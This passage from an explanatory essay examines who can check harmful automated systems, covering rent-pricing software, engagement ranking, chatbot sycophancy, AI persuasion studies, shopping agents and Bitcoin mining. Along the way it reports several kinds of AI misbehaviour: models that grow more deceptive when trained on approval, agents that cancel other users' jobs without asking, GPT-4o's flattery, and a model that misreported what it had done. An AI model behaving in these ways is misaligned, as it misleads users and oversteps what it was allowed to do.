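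Several landlords have settled too. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for one of them, Willow Bridge, would ban it from using other companies' software that requires or pays it to accept recommended rents. Tenants also sued RealPage and many landlords. A court in Tennessee has approved the settlement of that case, according to an October filing reported by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

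### When managers override a price

The settlement makes overrides easier, which helps tenants only if managers use them to lower rents. Field studies give little reason to expect this. In an experiment at a pharmacy chain, store managers who gained the power to set prices tended to raise those of expensive drugs, especially in shops with little competition, and the chain lost sales and revenue.

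*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* found that hotel managers followed the software's recommended prices very closely, though with a delay. The delay could help or hurt guests, depending on whether prices were rising or falling.

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied these overrides in two experiments with over 700,000 products (*Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*). In one experiment, the company blocked the overrides that were forecast to do badly, and its profits rose significantly. Other overrides improved the company's results.

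Zalando judged an override by its effect on the company. If a manager had cut a price out of sympathy for customers, it would probably have looked like a mistake, and a system that blocks unprofitable overrides would block it too.

Overrides can also affect later recommendations. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises research, partly by one of the consultancy's own experts, which found that overrides change the sales data an algorithm learns from. For example, if managers always reject very high prices, the algorithm gets no evidence of how many customers those prices would drive away.

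### What the operator stands to lose

Operators stop a system when their share of the harm, sL, is greater than their gain, G. A landlord who overcharges tenants gains a lot and bears almost none of the harm.

Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,000 a month. If all the landlords in the area raise their rents to $1,050, two of this landlord's tenants leave. The other 98 pay $102,900, so the landlord gains $2,900 a month. The remaining tenants pay $4,900 more, and the two who left lose perhaps $50 between them, so the total harm is $4,950. Lowering the rent would become worthwhile for the landlord only if the landlord had to bear 59 per cent of that harm.

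The share has to be this high because most of the harm is money that moves from tenants to the landlord. In the earlier example, the system did 100 of harm for a gain of 6, so a share of just over 6 per cent was enough.

Better monitoring doesn't help either, because the value of watching, p(sL − G), is negative here. A landlord who notices the problem sooner has no more reason to act on it. This landlord would see the kind of warnings that might have saved Knight Capital only as signs that the software was working.

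### Rivals and courts

The usual reply is that a rival will undercut anyone who charges too much, and this does restrain a landlord who follows bad advice alone. In the example, a landlord who raised the rent when others did not might lose eight tenants. The other 92 would pay $96,600, leaving the landlord $3,400 worse off, so the landlord would probably reverse the increase. Competition is a much weaker restraint when neighbouring landlords follow the same advice.

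A rival whose building is full also gains nothing by charging less, because it has no flats for extra tenants and new buildings take years to plan and build. The complaint lists 595 zip codes (postal areas), each with at least 1,000 flats, where five or fewer landlords managed more than half the flats. In Calvano's experiments, extra competitors reduced the additional profit without removing it. With two firms, it was about 85 per cent of what a cartel would earn, and with four it was 56 per cent. Petrol stations can serve more drivers quickly, but even their prices seem to have risen once both local competitors had the software.

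Courts could make the operator bear more of the harm by ordering it to pay damages. In private US antitrust suits, victims can recover three times their losses. The invented landlord would then owe three times $4,900, so a chance of about 20 per cent of having to pay would be enough to make the overcharge not worthwhile. With ordinary damages, the chance would have to be 59 per cent.

The actual payments look much too small for this. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official site for the tenants' settlement, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for leases between October 2018 and November 2025. Divided among 3 million flats, that is about $120 each, or $1.41 a month. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that such software cost tenants in the buildings that used it an average of about $70 a month. If that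 is right, the defendants have paid back about 2 per cent of the harm.

This comparison is rough because the companies deny wrongdoing, the real overcharge could be much smaller, and they have also paid lawyers and settled other cases. Courthouse News reports that Greystar, which manages over 820,000 flats, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, or less than $9 per flat. Even if the software had raised rents by only $10 a month, the fund would still cover only 14 per cent of the overcharge. The ban on sharing private data may do more than the payments because it removes some of the gain.

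Liability has a bigger gap, because the main US law against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements between firms. In the RealPage case the government could point to contracts, shared data and meetings between competitors. If each firm buys its own algorithm and the algorithms learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement, as Brown argues about the trading algorithms. The settlement still lets RealPage use public data, including advertised rents, and algorithms can respond to those too. A law against high prices as such would avoid this problem, but a court would have to decide what the competitive price should have been.

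### One agent for each user

People can also make a group worse off without overcharging anyone, if each has an AI agent that looks after only that person's interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce, comparing a team of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everybody.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent scored 64 per cent, while a team whose members could message each other scored 30 per cent. In another set, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic and gave the relevant facts over several calls. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent succeeded for 93 per cent of patients,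 compared with 57 per cent for a team.

Selfishness explains only part of this. As the teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times in a typical run. Yet the group usually got more valuable work done in those runs. Often the main problem was that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

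Such failures are easier to fix than a landlord's incentives. In the budget scenarios, adding an agent to lead the team improved results for teams of every size. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. Users would presumably welcome these changes, since most of them would benefit.

A single coordinator can be harmful when it serves only one side of a market. The American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) describes RealPage's alleged role as an "algorithmic cartel manager". The software would help landlords coordinate their rents, so that each earned more than they would by competing. Paliskara and colleagues scored their coordinator on the results for everyone who shared the budget or the calendar. Scoring a rent coordinator on landlords' revenue leaves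 out harm to tenants.

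## Customers whose choices steer the system

Tenants could influence the rent software only by turning down a flat. Customers have more influence over a system that learns from what they buy, click on or rate highly. An online shop may rank its products by sales, and a chatbot's developer may train it on answers that people gave a thumbs-up. These customers also bear much of the harm when the system serves them badly, so they have a good reason to stop it if they notice.

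The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Either can check a system. But customers who keep choosing without complaining are signalling the system to continue.

People can choose things in the moment that they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who opens an app to look at a friend's photographs may spend half an hour reading a quarrel and then regret it, but the app records only the time spent.

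Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each see 100 posts a day. Each user clicks on 6 posts if the app shows calm ones and 10 if it shows quarrels, though most of them would say they prefer the calm ones. Software that maximises clicks will show quarrels, which raises the total from 6,000 clicks a day to 10,000. If 100 users leave because of the quarrels, the total is still 9,000. More than 400 would have to leave before it fell below the total for calm posts. The software also gets no more clicks from users who leave, so it goes on learning from the people who mind quarrels least.

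### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win an audience's approval and measured how truthful the models remained. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 then chose between competing versions of each message.

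The audience members were language models, not people. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with its own written personality.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model only on the version that won the vote, including the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both versions, which gave it some information about why a message won.

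Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and stories. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators tested how accurate those checks were.

| Setting | Model | Training | Contests won | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
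| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
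| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figures combine results from different rows. For sales, it pairs a 6.3 per cent increase with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With text feedback, Llama gained 5.9 points in sales contests.

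The paper pairs election figures from two different models. The 4.9 per cent gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, but the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populist rhetoric come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama with text feedback produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 per cent in engagement while producing 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

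These percentages make some of the changes look larger than they were. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches in every 1,000, and the 188.6 per cent rise in false posts amounts to about 31 more in every 1,000. The gains measure how often one version of a message beat another, not sales or votes in the ordinary sense.

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but problems still increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across the behaviours they measured. Success and dishonesty did not always rise together, though. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, while Llama's social media posts won more contests and contained fewer false claims. Training on approval seems to make false claims more common in most settings, without making them necessary for success.

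One reason may be that the audience saw only the competing messages and could not check them against the facts. After training with text feedback, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not give the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. The simulated customers could do neither, so they could amplify the system but lacked most of a real buyer's power to check it.

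El and Zou later tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons. That is 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. These people also judged the pitches without receiving the product.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a way to improve people's well-being. The company was also worried because users were commenting and posting less. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described the results in 2021, using leaked internal documents.

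Facebook's new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. The company wanted to encourage conversations between friends, but people also write long comments when they are angry.

Publishers and politicians soon adapted. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that divisive posts were doing unusually well. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent because of the new ranking. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though the party may have disliked the change too. It would have lost readers to its rivals if it had kept to positive posts.

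Some Facebook staff tried to check the system. They had found that giving extra weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares also spread misinformation, and the company removed that weight for political and health content. In 2020 they proposed removing it for other subjects too. According to an internal account of the discussion, Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead if the change would noticeably reduce the interactions Facebook was trying to increase.

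Another experiment compared users' considered opinions with their behaviour. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Staff trained software to predict which posts people would call bad, then showed those posts less often. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version of the change.

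A fix does not always reduce engagement. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook had at first counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, and finally cut its value to zero in September 2020. Staff had argued for years about whether reducing misinformation conflicted with keeping engagement up. After the change, users saw less misinformation, and their activity did not fall.

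Facebook denied that its ranking had caused political division, saying that division had been growing for decades. The internal documents can't show how much of the anger would have appeared anyway, but they are good evidence that publishers and parties changed what they produced in response to the score.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had people test an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and they liked it. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. Adding them, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement, under control.

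OpenAI compared several candidate versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. Managers had to choose between these doubts and the favourable results, and they released HH on 25 April.

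Complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and started restoring an earlier version the next day. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The users in the test and the managers who relied on their ratings amplified the flattery. The tone team tried to check it but could not block the release. The users who complained did check it within three days, probably because the flattery was so obvious and embarrassing. They had less effect on the milder version that replaced HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version that the company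 had just restored.

Ratings and A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate does not show that the chatbot caused their symptoms. A test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, and their reactions would barely affect the average. Someone in that state may also rate a flattering answer highly.

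In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions, but some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Customer pressure, which had earlier helped to remove a flattering model, now gave the company a reason to make its replacement friendlier.

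Users who missed GPT-4o had already persuaded OpenAI to keep it available. They protested again when the company prepared to retire it in February 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were trying to recreate it themselves. Many had used both models for months, and some presumably still preferred the warmer one after thinking about it, so they were probably not all acting on impulse. An operator that wants to follow its customers' considered wishes will find that those wishes conflict.

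### How far AI can change what people choose

Customers' preferences shape the system, but a persuasive system can also influence what they want. A purchase or a high rating may then partly measure how persuasive the system was.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

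The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were also very poor at telling which partners had made things up.

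AI also had an advantage when small amounts of real money were at stake. People could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A fading effect still matters if the system's score depends on what people do immediately. A sales agent that gets credit for each purchase would benefit from nearly all of the initial effect, even if the customer later lost interest in the product.

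Covert persuasion looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

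This experiment is closer to everyday use than a paid debate and is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can greatly change its users' political views without their noticing. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so studies that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise contrasts the strong results in studies with the lack of evidence that AI persuades people on that scale outside them.

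Shopping gives a system a better opportunity, because a customer who asks what to buy has already raised the subject and may not have a firm view. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to promote. Afterwards, they asked participants which books the system seemed to have favoured. The last column shows the average share of each participant's answers that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

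| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

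Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, which fits the weak effect of covert political arguments. But the chatbot still nearly doubled the share of people who chose a promoted book, compared with the search page. A seller might accept the smaller effect if very few customers noticed.

The warning and labels made little difference. But a short warning that AI can be told to persuade did help in two studies of political persuasion with 3,208 people, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). People may resist a political argument once they know its purpose, yet see a sponsored book as an ordinary advertisement for something they might enjoy.

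Salvi and colleagues also measured what people wanted after reflection. Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let participants choose again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it.

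That result may be too reassuring about real shops. The researchers promoted books at random, so the promoted ones were no worse than the rest on average. A shop would have more reason to promote whatever earned it the most, and customers might regret those purchases more often.

### When an agent does the shopping

Customers can now leave much of this choosing to their own AI agents. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to a cheaper subscription tier in December, in competition with Meta's agent Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The agent detects the drop, checks whether the shop will match the lower price, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

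An agent like this could make customers a stronger check. Few people have time to watch the price of everything they have bought, so the agent makes them more likely to notice a bad deal. It could also act on what they want on reflection. Someone who regrets buying clothes late at night could set a monthly limit in advance, and the shop's software would then learn from purchases that fit the limit. If a company's agents stopped buying from a dishonest shop, the shop could lose thousands of customers at once.

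All this depends on the agent being harder to fool than its owner, and the shopping agents that bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time were not. Sellers can also test thousands of descriptions on an agent to find the one it chooses most often, much as El and Zou's models learned to please a simulated audience. The shop's software would then learn what persuades agents, which may have little to do with what people like.

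The company behind the agent has interests too. Dots users pay a subscription, whereas Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Suppose the cut were 2 per cent and the company had to return its share of any refund. It would then lose $6 by getting a customer a $300 refund, and earn nothing when the agent advised against a purchase. A subscription gives the company more reason to save its customers money, but also a reason to make the agent hard to leave.

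Customers can still check what an AI buys for them. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval. Approval should prevent many unwanted purchases, but it is a weaker check than choosing, because the customer may see only one product. The e-book readers also approved their own purchases, and most of those who had talked to an openly persuasive chatbot picked a book it was promoting.

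Customers can also return what they bought, complain, or cancel the agent. To do so they need to know what the agent did, and they may have only its own report. In September OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. The company caught that fault before customers had to. Customers could catch a similar fault by comparing the agent's report with bank statements and order confirmations, but many people use an agent to avoid reading those records.

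## People paid to expand the system

A customer who distrusts a shopping agent can cancel it. People who sell a system its computers, electricity or labour have less reason to stop it, because they earn more as it grows. The clearest example is the digital currency Bitcoin, which has no mind. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched it in January 2009 as software that anyone could run. It has no owner or staff, yet it now uses roughly half a per cent of the world's electricity, because its rules reward people for adding machines.

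### How Bitcoin pays for its growth

Bitcoin needs one agreed record of who has paid whom, without a bank to keep it. People called *miners* compete to add the next *block*, a batch of about 2,000 transactions. Their machines make random guesses until one guess passes a test. The winner receives a fixed number of new bitcoins plus users' transaction fees. A miner with more guesses per second (a higher *hash rate*) wins more often.

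The software adjusts the difficulty of the test about every two weeks so someone wins roughly every ten minutes no matter how many machines take part, and extra machines produce no extra coins. MacKenzie calls this a treadmill in *Pick a nonce and try a hash* (2019). One ordinary computer could do all the record-keeping, but its owner could then exclude payments or demand high fees, which is why Satoshi wanted many miners.

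Suppose 100 bitcoin-mining machines share rewards of $1,000 a day and each uses $5 of electricity a day. Each makes $5 of profit, so people add machines until there are 200 and the profit is gone. If a new type of machine runs at the same speed on half the electricity, the number can grow to 400, and the total electricity bill is still $1,000. If the price of bitcoin then doubles, the number can grow to 800.

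Other businesses profit from this race. In 2010 the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz began mining with a graphics chip and won so many coins that Satoshi asked him to hold back. Bitcoins were worth almost nothing then, and he agreed. From 2013, firms sold chips built only for mining. MacKenzie reports that one of them, Bitmain, seemed to earn more from selling its machines than from mining with them. Power companies also benefit. Semret (2022), in *Dynamics of Bitcoin mining*, explains that wind farms and dams often produce electricity when nobody nearby needs it, and that miners will buy it cheaply and switch off when other demand returns.

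### When mining pays

Semret's condition for mining to be worthwhile is that the reward for a block at least covers the cost of finding it:

P × (R + F) ≥ e × E + K

- P is the price of one bitcoin.
- R is the number of new coins in a block, and F is the fees, also in bitcoin.
- e is the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and E is the number of kilowatt-hours that all miners use per block.
- K is the wear on their machines over the same time.

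R is now 3.125, and *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61%* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, puts F at about 0.0265. Revenue figures for 6 December in Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026) imply a bitcoin price of about $43,600, close to the $45,000 reported a day earlier in Heffernan's *Quantum Fears Hit Bitcoin* (2026). A block therefore pays about $137,400. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, this would buy 2.75 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady 16.5 gigawatts at six blocks an hour. If all miners paid that price for electricity, they could not use more power than this for long without losing money.

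The same calculation works for one machine. Bitcoin's mining difficulty is 145.09 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). Multiplying it by 2³² gives the average number of guesses needed to find a block, about 6.2 × 10²³. Bitmain's S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses a second, so it would find a block about once in 73 years. Miners avoid this wait by pooling their machines and sharing the rewards.

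| | S21 XP | S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses per second | 270 trillion | 120 trillion |
| Power use | 3,645 watts | 2,760 watts |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Electricity per day at 5 cents | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Break-even electricity price | 5.9 cents | 3.5 cents |

The older machine is worth running only if power costs less than 3.5 cents. The newer one is worth running for someone who already owns it, but it is hardly worth buying. If it cost $3,000, it would take more than ten years to pay for itself, even with no repairs.

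### A paperclip maximiser that pays people

infoShare's *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?* develops the comparison between Bitcoin and a runaway AI that came up on LessWrong. Bostrom's paper-clip machine does not need to be clever, the article argues, as long as it can get resources. Bitcoin's rules reward hash rate as a stand-in for security, and a higher hash rate takes more electricity. People can unplug a machine that sits in one place, but not one that runs on thousands of computers with different owners. The article also quotes the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who described Bitcoin as a new form of life: "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive."

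The article said that Bitcoin was on track to use more electricity than the United States by July 2019. It still uses far less. The hash rate in late November was 1,033 million trillion guesses a second. If every machine were as efficient as one of the two in the table, the network would use between 14 and 24 gigawatts, or about 120 to 210 terawatt-hours a year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2025 estimate, 138 terawatt-hours, is within that range. The United States uses over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year.

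The forecast failed partly because Bitcoin's rules limit the total reward for using electricity. A paper-clip maximiser would value every extra clip, but miners as a group receive 3.125 new coins per block whether they run one machine or ten million. Their budget can grow only if buyers pay more for the coins or users pay higher fees.

The computation also protects the currency, because anyone who controlled more than half of the hash rate could spend the same coins twice. Semret estimated in January 2022 that an attacker would need about $25 billion of equipment and $4 billion of electricity a year, and would earn more by mining honestly. But spending on mining follows the price of bitcoin, and nobody sets it by working out how much protection the currency needs. A wave of speculation can therefore pay for far more mining even if there is no new threat. In that respect, the comparison with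 a proxy is a good one.

### Smaller rewards, lower prices and bans

One limit Satoshi wrote into the rules is that the number of new coins per block halves about every four years. It has fallen from 50 to 3.125. The halvings haven't yet reduced miners' dollar income over the long run. When MacKenzie wrote, a block paid 12.5 new coins worth about $60,000, and today's 3.125 are worth more than twice that. But to offset every future halving, the price of a coin would have to double every four years, rising about a thousandfold in 40 years. Higher fees could replace the lost coins, but fees currently make up less than 1 per cent of miners' rewards.

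Falling prices have a quicker effect. Bitcoin traded at around $110,000 in late October 2025, when mining difficulty reached its record. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty fell by about 20 per cent by mid-June, then recovered much of the loss in October. According to the data firm Glassnode, quoted by 品傳媒, the hash rate in November was about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, the first annual fall since 2021.

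That is a small response to a price drop of about 60 per cent, partly because much of the drop came in the past few weeks. Reuters' *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) links the latest fall to fears that AI could help break the encryption behind the currency. Miners have also already paid for their machines, so they keep running them as long as the income covers the electricity.

The difficulty adjustment also limits how far mining can shrink. If a fifth of the machines stop, each of the others earns 25 per cent more coins once difficulty falls. The older machine in the table would break even at 5 cents if difficulty fell by 31 per cent. A miner who quits on principle has the same effect as one who quits over money, because in both cases rivals collect the coins and some of them buy more machines. Refusing to take part is therefore a very weak check unless many people do it together.

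Governments can force many people to stop at once. China announced a crackdown on mining in May 2021, and within about two months the network had lost around half its hash rate. As Semret's model predicts, the test then became easier, profits rose, and miners elsewhere could afford more expensive electricity. The test's difficulty was back at its old high after 253 days. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that the United States had become the largest host of mining, and that about a fifth of mining was again taking place in China despite the ban.

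By 7 November 2026, bitcoin's mining difficulty had been below its 2025 record for 374 days, so low prices have held mining back for longer than the biggest government ban did. This comparison slightly understates the ban's effect, because bitcoin's price reached a new record a few months later and drew miners back. A ban in several large countries during a slump would probably work much better.

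Mining firms have also found a more profitable customer in AI companies, which need buildings with the large power connections that miners already have. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific will leave Bitcoin mining by the end of December, and that CleanSpark has signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion. Another miner, Hut 8, has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

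These moves restrain Bitcoin, though the firms still sell power and space to whoever pays most. Mining chips can't run AI models, so the old machines are useful only to someone with cheaper electricity. The sites will keep using power, and their owners now profit from AI's growth.

### Why nobody votes to cut the reward

People could reduce Bitcoin's electricity use by changing its rules to pay miners fewer new coins. MacKenzie writes that people vote on such a change by either downloading a new version of the software or keeping the old one, and that those with more computing power have more influence. To support the change, miners would have to vote to cut their own income.

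However, users can block changes that miners support, because miners who adopt rules that users reject earn coins that few people want to buy. In 2017, companies that included miners with more than 80 per cent of the hash rate backed a plan for larger blocks, then abandoned it because many users would not adopt it.

People who hold bitcoin have a better reason to want a cut in the mining reward, since they pay for mining through fees and through new coins that dilute the value of their own. Semret put this cost at 1.8 per cent of the currency's value a year in 2022, and after the 2024 halving it is about 0.8 per cent. If the reward fell by half today, someone with one coin would save around $240 before the next halving, due in 2028. But if there were a 2 per cent chance that a dispute over the cut would split the currency and halve its price, the expected loss would be about $436. Many holders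 also bought bitcoin because they believed nobody could change the schedule, and a cut would show that people can.

Neighbours who put up with fan noise and people harmed by power station emissions have no vote on the rules unless they also own bitcoin or run the software. The harm is an externality, and almost none of it falls on the people who could change the rules.

Holders react differently when they themselves are at risk. Halvorsen (2026), in *Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000*, reports that nine developers of Bitcoin's main software have promised proposals by January 2027 to protect it against quantum computers. Users will still have to agree on one and install it.

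Another cryptocurrency, Ethereum, made a much larger change in September 2022, when it abolished mining and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. Its developers had planned this for years. The new rules shifted rewards from miners to holders who put up their coins as a deposit, so the people whose agreement mattered had a reason to give it. Ethereum's miners had as much to lose as Bitcoin's would, but they couldn't prevent the change.

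### Truth Terminal

Bitcoin's rules set out exactly what miners will earn, but in 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal attracted money without promising anyone anything. Andy Ayrey, a developer and artist in New Zealand, had trained it partly on conversations between AI models. In some of these conversations, the models turned an obscene internet joke into a mock religion. Truth Terminal posted on the social network X about this religion and about wanting money. In July the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a gift.

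In October an anonymous person created a digital coin, GOAT, based on the same joke. The chatbot promoted it, speculators rushed to buy, and people sent some of the coins to the chatbot's wallet. By mid-November the market value of all GOAT coins had passed $1 billion. Within a few months the coins had lost more than 90 per cent of that value.

People did nearly all the important work behind Truth Terminal, the chatbot that news reports called the first AI millionaire. Ayrey managed its account, reviewed its posts and controlled the wallet, and someone else created the coin. Speculators only had to expect that other buyers would pay more later, even if they didn't believe in the chatbot. Hedge funds that bought technology shares in 1999 made a similar bet.

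The $1 billion was also a valuation, not a sum that anyone had paid. There were about a billion coins, so a single sale at $1 valued them all at $1 billion, but the price would have collapsed if the holders had tried to sell together. Andreessen confirmed his gift, and the coin trades are in a public record. These facts show that a chatbot can attract real money, but not that it could have kept or spent any of it without Ayrey.

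### AI agents that hire people

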